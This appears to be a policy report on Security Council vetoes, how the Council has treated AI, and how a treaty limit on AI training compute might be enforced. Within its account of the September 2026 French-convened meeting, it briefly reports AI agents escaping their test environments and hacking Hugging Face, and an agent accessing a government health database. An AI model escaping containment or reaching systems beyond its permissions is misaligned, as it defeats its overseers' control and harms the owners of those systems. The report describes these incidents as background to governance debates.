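There is no comparable evidence that permanent members now threaten vetoes earlier or more often. They may not mind the debates enough to try to avoid them. Russia used one in July 2022 to blame the sponsors before the whole UN membership, arguing that vetoes are often "the consequence of a tactical struggle in the Council" in which sponsors want to portray an opponent in a bad light.

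Some Assembly members want the initiative to lead to more than speeches. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, asked in November 2025 whether the Assembly should make recommendations to the parties to a conflict, or to the Council itself, according to Global Issues' *Security Council’s veto power is ‘poster child’ of global gridlock, says Baerbock*. Another proposal is a standing group to help states prepare an Assembly resolution after each veto. Either change would give sponsors more reason to call a vote they expect to lose, but also give permanent members more reason to stop the draft beforehand.

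### Has opposition grown, or has more of it become visible?

The rise in vetoes could mean that permanent members oppose more proposals, or that sponsors drop fewer of them in private. Suppose that in one decade permanent members warned sponsors against 40 drafts. Sponsors dropped 30 of them, which count as hidden vetoes, and permanent members vetoed the other ten. In the next decade permanent members vetoed 20. If they again warned against 40 drafts, hidden vetoes fell from 30 to 20. If sponsors instead dropped three-quarters of the opposed drafts, as before, permanent members warned against 80 and hidden vetoes rose to 60.

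| | First decade | Second decade, if opposition doubles | Second decade, if sponsors become bolder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a permanent member warned against | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Drafts that sponsors dropped or weakened | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Drafts vetoed | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of warnings that ended in a veto | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Hidden vetoes double in one case and fall by a third in the other. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know how many drafts drew a warning each year and what their sponsors did next. They would also need to group drafts by negotiation, so that two votes in one week on Syrian aid aren't counted as two separate disputes.

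The evidence partly supports both explanations. Vetoes on Syria began only after the war there did, so new conflicts have clearly given permanent members more to disagree about. The recent fall in unanimous votes also suggests deeper disagreement, although members may simply have become more willing to show it. The rise in drafts that fell short of nine votes is better evidence of boldness, because no veto was needed to defeat them, but it mostly reflects Russia's habits. Sievers and Daws cite both polarising subjects and members' greater willingness to show their divisions, but they don't estimate how much each contributed. They argue that votes of this kind expose existing deadlocks instead of creating them.

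The same uncertainty applies when vetoes become rarer. In June 2026 the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) welcomed the fall in vetoes from 2024 to 2025, though it remained concerned about how members use the power. Fewer vetoes would be good news if permanent members had started letting more drafts pass, but bad news if sponsors had stopped trying, as they apparently did on several subjects in early 2026.

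The proposed project to document veto threats could collect the missing figures from now on. Reconstructing them for 2000–2009, when permanent members vetoed only 14 drafts, would be much harder because many of the diplomats who dropped drafts in those years have retired and their governments' files are mostly still closed.

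## What has the Security Council done about AI, and who has objected?

No Council member is known to have put a draft resolution on artificial intelligence to a vote, so the public record contains no veto or failed draft on the subject. The Council has discussed AI repeatedly since July 2023, and in October 2024 it issued a presidential statement on scientific developments in general. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (March 2026) identifies that statement as the only text the Council had adopted on technology as a subject in its own right.

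### The meetings

| Date | Convener | Subject | Text adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI | None |
| 21 October 2024 | Switzerland | Scientific developments and security | Presidential statement |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI and its use in conflicts | None |
| 24–25 September 2025 | South Korea | AI and international security (open debate) | None |
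| 23 September 2026 | France | Safety risks from the most advanced AI | None reported |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Conflict resolution and rapid technological change (open debate) | None reported |

Each convener held the Council presidency that month. AI has no agenda item or regular reporting cycle of its own, so it mostly comes up when a president chooses it as a theme. States outside the Council can also speak in an open debate.

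Members have also met informally. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held a meeting on AI and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece organised another on trustworthy AI in April 2025 with France, South Korea and several states outside the Council. Both used the Arria formula, which lets any member invite the others to an informal discussion without the Council's agreement. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025, and nearly two-thirds used this format, partly because the subject is politically sensitive. On 2 September 2026 members held an interactive dialogue, another kind of informal meeting, on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

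The French meeting three weeks later was the first to focus on the dangers of increasingly capable AI systems, including that people could lose control of them. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the background. A UN scientific panel had just published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. France argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

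Latvia's debate in November was broader. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026) lists early warning, peacekeeping, disinformation and autonomous weapons among the themes. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, asked for pre-release tests of AI models, independent evaluations and shared information about incidents, according to the news site Mixnews. An international AI agreement might contain duties like these, but Latvia wasn't asking the Council to impose them. Its ambassador had said at the start of the month that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI, a task she left to the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*).

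### What each permanent member wants

The United States convened the December 2024 briefing under President Joe Biden, but under Donald Trump it has become the firmest opponent of UN authority over AI. In February 2026 an American diplomat told the General Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", AP (2026) reported. She added that the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that September that talks between countries about AI must not turn into global governance, the Center on International Cooperation reported.

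This objection is to international control, and it leaves room for discussion. In March 2026 the United States convened a Council briefing on critical minerals, which its concept note described as vital to AI and robotics. In September it also reached a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation contrasts that agreement with the UN's slower processes, which are open to all states. The American statements don't show how the United States would vote if another country broke an agreement they had both chosen to join.

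China argued the opposite at the September 2026 meeting. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, the Russian technology site CNews reported. He said the opposing position would help some major powers preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". A year earlier, China had asked for ethical norms and accountability mechanisms, and urged the Council to treat the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks as a priority.

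China supports shared governance, but that doesn't necessarily mean it supports enforcement by the Council. In 2025 it emphasised threats from non-state groups, which a resolution could address without accusing any government. When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024, China called the matter "highly specialized and technical" and preferred to take it to other forums.

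Russia mainly objects to using the Council as the forum for AI. In September 2025 its representative questioned how AI as a general theme related to the Council's mandate, and argued for more inclusive bodies. At the December 2024 briefing Russia had warned against imposing rules led by the West, according to the UN's summary. In November 2026 its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council that the UN Charter and existing international law were "as relevant as ever" despite technological change (TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*). Russia has also said it sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI, according to the Russian site 72news.

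France and the United Kingdom are more willing to use the Council. The United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting on AI, and France convened the one on advanced systems. But France has said the Council's role should complement other UN work. Neither country is reported to have proposed a resolution.

Russia's argument about the mandate is legally weak when a particular incident endangers peace. The Charter refers to threats to the peace without specifying the technology behind them, and the Council has wide discretion to decide what counts as such a threat. In resolution 2177 of 2014, it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which involved no weapon or hostile government.

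The argument is stronger against using the Council to write general rules, since fifteen states would be legislating for 193. Several governments with no veto share this concern. Egypt made the same point about cyber rules in June 2024. Brazil warned in July 2023 against treating AI too much as a security matter, though it accepted that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents. A resolution enforcing rules that states have already agreed to would partly avoid the objection.

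Russia raised a separate problem in the June 2024 debate on cyber threats. It argued that the source of an attack is extremely hard to identify, so Council discussions could become exchanges of unsubstantiated allegations. Russia benefits from this argument because other governments often accuse it of cyberattacks, but the difficulty is real. Investigators may trace an operation to a particular computer without learning who ordered it, and governments often want strong evidence before they publicly accuse another state.

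The Center on International Cooperation argues that the debates matter even when they produce no text. When states repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" over weapons, they may gradually create customary international law, which arises from what states do and what they accept as legally binding. The debates can also slow that process, because if the United States keeps publicly rejecting global governance of AI, other states will find it harder to claim that a general duty exists, or that it binds the United States.

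### How the 2024 statement was weakened

Switzerland, then an elected member, wrote the October 2024 statement. Members agreed that scientific advances could both benefit and endanger international security, and committed to taking those advances into account more systematically.

Earlier drafts apparently asked for more. Security Council Report lists three provisions that didn't survive the negotiation:

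- Encouragement for the Secretary-General to include scientific advances in reports on situations before the Council.
- References to expert advice and partnerships with scientists, to give members better evidence.
- A reference to the need to anticipate the effects of scientific developments, as well as take them into account.

The first two would have given UN officials specific tasks. Without them, the commitment to be more systematic depends largely on whether individual members raise the subject. Security Council Report infers that members can accept general language about technology more easily than language with practical consequences for the Council's work.

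This is the best-documented dilution of a Council text that touches on AI, but it doesn't establish a hidden veto. The account doesn't identify who objected or describe a threat. Presidential statements need unanimity, so an elected member could also have had the provisions removed. The objections may have been about cost or the independence of the Secretary-General's reports, and may have had little to do with AI.

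Negotiators made a similar cut to the Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, even though no state had a veto. An earlier draft included an action point that called on states to identify and address the risks of military AI and reaffirmed that international law applies to digital technology. Negotiators removed the whole action point before adoption and kept only a general commitment to address the misuse of new technologies. Drafters who want broad agreement may therefore give up specific language even when a majority could outvote the objectors.

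### Texts that nobody pursued

The clearest example of an abandoned technology text is a draft presidential statement on cybersecurity. Estonia prepared it after convening the Council's first formal debate on cyber threats in June 2021, and showed it to other members one at a time. The draft expressed concern about malicious uses of digital technology and noted that existing international law applied to such uses.

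Members generally supported the aims of Estonia's proposed statement, but they disagreed about its language on international law, and some feared that it would interfere with negotiations in the General Assembly. Estonia dropped the proposal. Russia is an obvious candidate for one of the objectors because it was publicly making the argument about the General Assembly at the time, but Security Council Report doesn't name any. As with the Swiss text, any of the fifteen members could have blocked the statement, so although the obstruction is documented, it isn't clear that a permanent member was responsible.

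There is less evidence about the statement that Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia issued on AI on 31 December 2025. Slovenia initiated it on the last day of its Council term. The four governments recalled the Council's responsibility for peace, said that AI could worsen conflicts, and insisted that its use comply with international law. They took no position on how AI should be governed.

Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, attributes this caution to divisions among UN members about whether the Council should have any role. The format let four states speak for themselves without anyone else's consent, whereas a presidential statement would have needed the agreement of both the United States and Russia. Slovenia may therefore have censored itself by ruling one out in advance. But neither Pytlak nor Security Council Report mentions an earlier attempt to get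 a Council text, and the end of Slovenia's term is enough to explain the timing. Not signing doesn't necessarily mean opposition either, since South Korea and the United Kingdom didn't sign although both had convened Council meetings on AI.

Some ideas have never become drafts. In the September 2025 debate, Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI. Morocco suggested that the Council consider an approach to AI capabilities similar to resolution 1540, in which the Council ordered all states in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. This may be the closest any government has come to proposing binding Council action on AI, but Morocco had no Council seat at the time, and there is no report of a draft that followed.

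The lack of a draft resolution may reflect fear of a veto, or it may reflect how slowly the Council often legislates on a new theme. The Council held its first debate on small arms in 1999 and adopted its first general resolution on them in 2013, after six presidential statements. At the same pace, it would adopt a general resolution on AI in 2037. Governments also seldom ask the Council to act on particular incidents. In the letters about cyberattacks that Security Council Report examined, few states invoked the Charter article on threats to the peace, and they generally didn't request a meeting.

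One exception involved an accusation against a permanent member. In February 2020 Georgia wrote to the Council about a large cyberattack the previous October. Members considered an open briefing but chose a private discussion because of the scale of the attack and wider reservations about meeting in public. The discussion, on 5 March, produced no formal outcome. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States then told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Russia denied. Georgia hadn't formally asked for a meeting, let alone a resolution, so Russia had no proposal to block.

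Members that want the Council to do more have started to choose arrangements that don't need other members' approval. In March 2026 Security Council Report recommended an informal expert group on technology, partly because interested members could create one without consensus. Latvia and Greece created one on 23 October, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News, and planned its first meeting for November. The group can collect expertise and prepare members for negotiations, but it can't make binding decisions. The Center on International Cooperation concluded that a formal committee or a separate agenda item would require the permanent members to agree, which they currently don't. It expects the strongest resistance over military AI, from the permanent members developing it.

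### Division where nobody has a veto

General Assembly votes also show who objects. A resolution on AI can pass there even if a permanent member opposes it. Committees do much of the detailed work and approve drafts before the full Assembly considers them.

| Text | For–against–abstaining | Permanent members known to have opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, November 2024 | 165–2–6 | Russia |
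| Creation of a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, August 2025 | Adopted by consensus | None |
| Appointment of the panel's 40 members, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | United States |
| Russian draft on AI governance, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79–57–47 | United Kingdom, United States |

The first text encouraged states to address the risks and opportunities of military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it (UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The following August, the Assembly agreed to create the panel and the dialogue. According to the UN's account, the European Union welcomed the consensus as proof that the UN could still respond to new technology. Six months later, the United States objected to both the panel and the way its members had been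 chosen. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

Russia wrote the fourth text with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. It affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and supports the scientific panel and the dialogue. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. China, Brazil and India voted in favour.

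EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises the opponents' reasons from a UN press release. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The United Kingdom cited the lack of consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before its discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the next global dialogue.

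EconoTimes reported that the vote took place on 25 November with 47 abstentions, but Russian accounts give 42 abstentions, and Russia's UN mission dates the vote to 24 November. The earlier date is probably right, because Sputnik published the result shortly before midnight in New York on the 24th. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

The Russian draft might have failed in the Council even without a veto. Its 79 votes were enough in the Assembly, where abstentions don't count, but they came from only about 43 percent of the states that voted or abstained. The Council requires nine votes, or 60 percent of its members, so an abstention there makes adoption harder. By the same measure, the military AI text had 95 percent support and the panel appointments had 97 percent. If Council members had voted in similar proportions, both texts would have had more than nine votes,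 and a Russian or American no would have been a formal veto.

The comparison is rough, because the Council's members aren't a representative sample of the Assembly and governments may vote more freely on non-binding texts. The November vote also partly reflected a dispute about procedure and the draft's sponsor. Many of the states that objected had supported the same panel and dialogue in 2025. None of the four texts asked the Assembly to judge whether a particular country had broken an agreement.

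## What would an AI enforcement resolution meet before a vote?

No international agreement yet limits how large an AI model a state may train, so the Council has had no breach to consider. Researchers have drafted or outlined several such agreements, and many borrow from the IAEA, whose Board can report a state to the Council. The proposals differ in how much they rely on the Council to act after a report.

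### What the proposals assume about the veto

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes quotas on chip production and a global registry of computing power. It takes the NPT as a model and describes violations of that treaty as triggering "coordinated responses" through the IAEA's reports and the Council's authority. That description fits Iran after 2006, but the Council did not act on the IAEA's referrals of North Korea in 2003 or Syria in 2011.

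*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes referring a violator to an international enforcement body only after serious or repeated violations. The earlier steps would be to require it to fix the problem under closer monitoring and then to withdraw its certification. Participating states could also cut the violator off from chips and shared computing power without a Council resolution.

Other researchers treat the veto as a flaw to design around. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the nuclear system can't enforce its rules without the Council, where permanent members can protect their allies. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends that AI bodies adopt rules to stop powerful states from shielding themselves.

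The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge of an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A state with credible evidence of a serious breach could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage or an attack on a data centre. It would normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, but could skip these steps in an emergency.

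A veto in the Security Council therefore wouldn't stop enforcement under this draft. But the United States and China would each gain a new veto over inspections, including inspections of their own sites. The legal basis for attacks is also doubtful, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one.

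Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes another way around the veto. Signatories would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt AI development by withholding its key. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the technology for enforcing limits through chips is not yet reliable enough for a treaty. Finke assumes that without this technology, great powers' main reason to comply would be concern for their reputations.

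### A model above the limit

Suppose a large group of states, including all five permanent members, adopts the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that limit, nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The treaty body then reports that one member has trained a model above the limit and refused to admit inspectors.

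The time a state needs to reach the limit depends on its chips:

time = *C* / (*n* × *s* × *u*),

where *C* is the number of operations, *n* the number of chips, *s* the rated speed of each chip and *u* the share of that speed it achieves in practice. The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, which can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The table assumes that *u* is 0.5. It takes the cost from the draft's estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and leaves out buildings and power.

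| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | $0.5 million |
| 1,000 | 23 days | $31 million |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | $310 million |

The first row helps explain why the draft allows groups of up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. Many governments and companies could break the limit within a month using 1,000 chips. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would need 100,000 chips for almost eight months, at a cost of about $3 billion. A higher limit would leave fewer possible suspects, and a larger share of them would be permanent members or countries that host those members' companies.

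### From the report to the committee

The case would pass through seven stages, and most would leave little or no official record of opposition.

| Stage | Who could stop it | How | Would the official record show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Depends on the treaty body's rules | Refusing consent or voting no | Not in the Council's records |
| Agenda | Seven members together | Withholding their votes | Yes, if there is a vote |
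| First draft | The member that offers to write it | Not writing it | No |
| Finding of a threat to peace | A permanent member | Signalling a veto unless sponsors remove it | No |
| Inspections and sanctions | A permanent member | Signalling a veto unless sponsors soften them | No |
| Vote | A permanent member, or seven members together | Voting no, or withholding their votes | Yes |
| Sanctions committee | Any member | Placing a hold | Usually not |

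**Referral.** If the treaty body worked like the IAEA's Board, a majority could report a suspected violator to the Security Council even if a permanent member objected. If it worked like the Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could block the report. Any UN member could still bring the matter to the Security Council under Article 35 of the Charter, but without a finding by the treaty body, others could dismiss the complaint as a rival's accusation.

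The Council could discuss the report under an existing agenda item on threats to peace, or add a new item by a procedural vote, which permanent members can't veto. The Center on International Cooperation's view that a separate AI item needs their agreement is therefore a political judgement, though a reasonable one.

AI has no penholder, so anyone could write the first draft. An American drafter could leave out measures that would hurt American chip companies. An elected member might write a stronger text, but would need technical help from the treaty body. It could also lose months if a permanent member offered to draft instead and then delayed.

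Before imposing sanctions, the Council would have to find under Article 39 of the Charter that the breach threatened the peace. The Center on International Cooperation describes the article's application to AI as underdeveloped.

The suspect would have a good argument, because the limit is lower than the computing power that developers used to train some models in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model. The suspect could ask why a smaller training run endangers peace when people around the world already use models trained with more computing power.

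Sponsors could reply that better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so a new model could be much more dangerous than R1. They could also argue that the threat comes from secrecy, since rivals who suspect a hidden programme may start their own or attack it. Under the draft agreement, members must presume that unauthorised training above the limit aims at superintelligence, but that presumption wouldn't bind the Security Council.

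A permanent member might accept these arguments and still oppose the finding, for fear that another state would use it to justify an attack. China and Russia raised a similar concern about Iran in 2006.

The table shows how an invented draft resolution on inspections and sanctions might change in negotiation, and why a member that doesn't want to protect the suspect might ask for each change.

| Subject | First draft | After dilution | Another reason for the change |
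|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | The state must admit inspectors within 24 hours | The state should cooperate with the treaty body | Inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets |
| Chips | All states must stop selling it AI chips | States should be vigilant about sales | Hospitals and universities use the same chips |
| The model | The state must stop using it | No mention | Nobody could verify that every copy was out of use |

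Scher and colleagues try to make inspections acceptable by having inspectors share only relevant information. Both the requesting and the inspected state would also have to approve the inspection team. If sponsors copied this approval rule into a resolution, the inspected state could delay the inspection by rejecting proposed inspectors, even after the Council had ordered it.

**Vote and committee.** By the time of the vote, sponsors may have removed whatever a permanent member opposed, leaving no veto to record.

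After the resolution was adopted, any member of the sanctions committee could probably place a hold on an update to the definition of a banned chip. Chips change quickly, so one hold could leave newer ones outside the ban. The draft agreement partly addresses this problem by letting the head of its technical body make urgent changes immediately. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. A resolution could give similar powers to a panel of experts, if the permanent members agreed.

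### Evidence that members could dispute

Without inspectors on site, the treaty body would have to estimate the size of the training run from outside. Suppose satellite images and electricity use suggest that 2,000 H100 chips ran for 20 days. At full rated speed, the chips would have performed 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they achieved 40 percent of that speed, the state used about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and broke the limit. If they achieved 25 percent, it used about 0.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stayed within the limit. A permanent member that wanted to protect the suspect could cite the lower figure without disputing the observations.

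Members might also disagree about what to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement over whether such limits should cover only a model's initial training, or also later improvements and the computing power it uses in operation. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit for later training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify these agreements, leaves open whether ordinary computer processors and consumer graphics chips could also be used to violate them. If they could, counting only specialised AI chips would miss some of the evidence.

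The refusal to admit inspectors is easier to prove than the computing estimate, so sponsors would do better to base their case on the refusal and use the estimate as support. But the Council may not act even when the evidence is clear, as happened with North Korea in 2003.

Without a treaty, it would be harder to blame the state for what a company did. In cyber cases, Security Council Report explains, a government is responsible only if there is a clear link to it, such as control, funding or knowing tolerance. Under the treaty in the invented case, each member has promised to prevent illegal training by anyone within its jurisdiction, so the state would have broken its promise even if the company had acted alone.

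### Why delay could be enough

A state with 1,000 chips could finish the illegal training run in 23 days. The Council took 40 days to adopt its first resolution on North Korea in 1993, and it imposed sanctions on Iran 322 days after the 2006 referral. According to Finke, the fastest known construction of a data centre large enough for the most advanced models took about four months. If the Council took as long as it did with Iran, a suspected state could build such a data centre and start using it well before sanctions were imposed.

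A permanent member could protect a suspected violator without threatening a veto, simply by asking for more time. It could request another technical report or say that it was waiting for instructions. Other members couldn't easily tell this from honest caution, because the evidence would be complicated.

Once training was over, an order to stop it would be useless. Sponsors could demand access to the model, but the state might already have copied it elsewhere. Sponsors could still try to prevent the next training run by restricting chips, which are harder to hide than copies of a model.

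Scher and colleagues set much shorter deadlines. A suspect must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days and open a site within 24 hours of the order to inspect it. The Security Council has no comparable timetable, but it can act quickly when permanent members agree, as they did after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. An AI breach might not involve such a visible event to bring the members together.

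### Three suspects

How far the case went would depend heavily on the suspect's identity.

| Suspect | Likely objector | Most likely result | What the record would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent member | The suspect itself | No draft, or a formal veto | Nothing, unless sponsors forced a vote |
| A state that hosts a permanent member's companies | That permanent member, in private | A private settlement or a weaker text | A resolution with no veto, or nothing |
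| A state with no protector | Members worried about the precedent | A resolution, possibly diluted | A vote in favour |

If the suspect were a permanent member, such as the United States or China, sponsors would expect a veto. They might try a softer text under Chapter VI, where the suspect would have a duty to abstain, but permanent members rarely honour that duty. Forcing a recorded veto could still be useful if, as Finke assumes, reputation is the main thing that keeps a great power in the agreement, because the suspect would have to defend the breach in public. But forcing the veto might also push the suspect to leave the agreement.

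A breach by the United States or China would be the most urgent because they lead in AI development, and either could veto the response. Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company, which trains the model there. As the host state, Malaysia would be responsible under the agreement, but an investigation would also expose the two companies. The United States and China would both have reason to keep the companies out of the resolution.

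The United States already regulates some of this trade. In November 2026 it began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through foreign data centres, but it exempted companies headquartered in the United States. American diplomats might ask for a similar exemption in a Council text, as Russia did for its reactor in Iran.

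Washington might also order the American company to disconnect its customer. The Council would then not need a draft resolution, so the lack of one wouldn't be a hidden veto. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that President Trump promised to stop American companies from building data centres abroad. If he does, cases like this could become rarer.

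A resolution would have its best chance if no permanent member were protecting the suspected state, but permanent members might still object to the remedy. Russia might oppose language that could justify force, and the United States might oppose giving a UN body authority over AI.

Elected members could also hesitate to punish a small state for training a model weaker than those the United States and China already have. Many states accuse the nuclear powers of a similar double standard. If seven members withheld their votes for this reason, the draft would fail without any kind of veto.

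### The case for expecting agreement

The permanent members may agree about other countries' AI more easily than about their own. The best precedent is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. Under Chapter VII, it binds every state to deny non-state groups any help in obtaining weapons of mass destruction and to pass laws against the spread of those weapons. It also created a committee to monitor implementation, and the committee's mandate now runs until 2032. The five permanent members worked out the text among themselves over several months before sharing it with the elected members.

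They all wanted to keep these weapons from terrorists, and the resolution left their own arsenals alone. A similar text on AI could require states to stop criminals or terrorists from training dangerous models. The permanent members would mostly be restricting others, and the countries with the largest AI industries would have the most to lose from new competitors.

Resolution 1540 didn't accuse any state or impose sanctions, so no permanent member had a partner to protect. China still objected to a provision on intercepting shipments, and the sponsors removed it. The resolution also defines non-state actors as individuals or entities not acting under a state's lawful authority. If the Council's AI rules used a similar definition, they might not cover a company that trained a model with its government's permission. Resolution 1540 is therefore good evidence that the Council could make general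 rules about AI, but weaker evidence that it would punish a particular government.

China and the United States have also begun to cooperate directly. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), closely match, but the White House's uses "super intelligence" where China's uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

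The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks. Before the summit, Bessent had said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

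None of this commits either country to limiting training or to punishing those who break a limit. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but not to discuss comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. The two countries also continued to compete over chips, and China objected to the new American licence rule days before the Shenzhen summit.

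The invented case itself gives a better reason for optimism. It assumes that all five permanent members have joined the agreement, which would require far more trust than they have now. Governments that had accepted a strict limit and foreign inspectors would presumably consider illegal training dangerous, so their present disagreements may be a poor guide to how they would vote. But China and Russia both joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and later refused to recognise the return of sanctions under it.

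*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that enforcement might hardly be needed. If leaders understood that a race to superintelligence would endanger them all, the prospect of conflict could be enough to stop them from starting the race. This is more plausible for an open race than for a single model slightly above a computing limit, which a government might consider safe. The argument also implies that the Council wouldn't need to vote, so it isn't evidence that a resolution would pass.

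Closer cooperation between the United States and China could keep cases away from the Council. The two countries might use their incident channel to agree on the evidence and then bring the other members a finished text, as the permanent members did in 2004. They might also settle the matter privately, without showing the Council anything.

### Why the lack of AI vetoes means little

The Council has no known votes on an AI resolution, and so no known vetoes of one. Suppose that it votes on *n* AI drafts, each with the same, independent chance *p* of a veto. The chance that none is vetoed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten votes, *p* would have to be above about 26 percent before that chance fell below one in 20. With no votes, the formula gives 1 for every *p* below 100 percent, so the record doesn't favour any estimate of *p* over another.

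Even ten successful votes might be misleading, because sponsors would probably begin with texts they expected to pass. Passing a general resolution on terrorists' use of AI would be weak evidence that the Council would order inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre. As in the earlier example of 100 proposals, sponsors could drop any number of riskier drafts without changing the number of vetoes.
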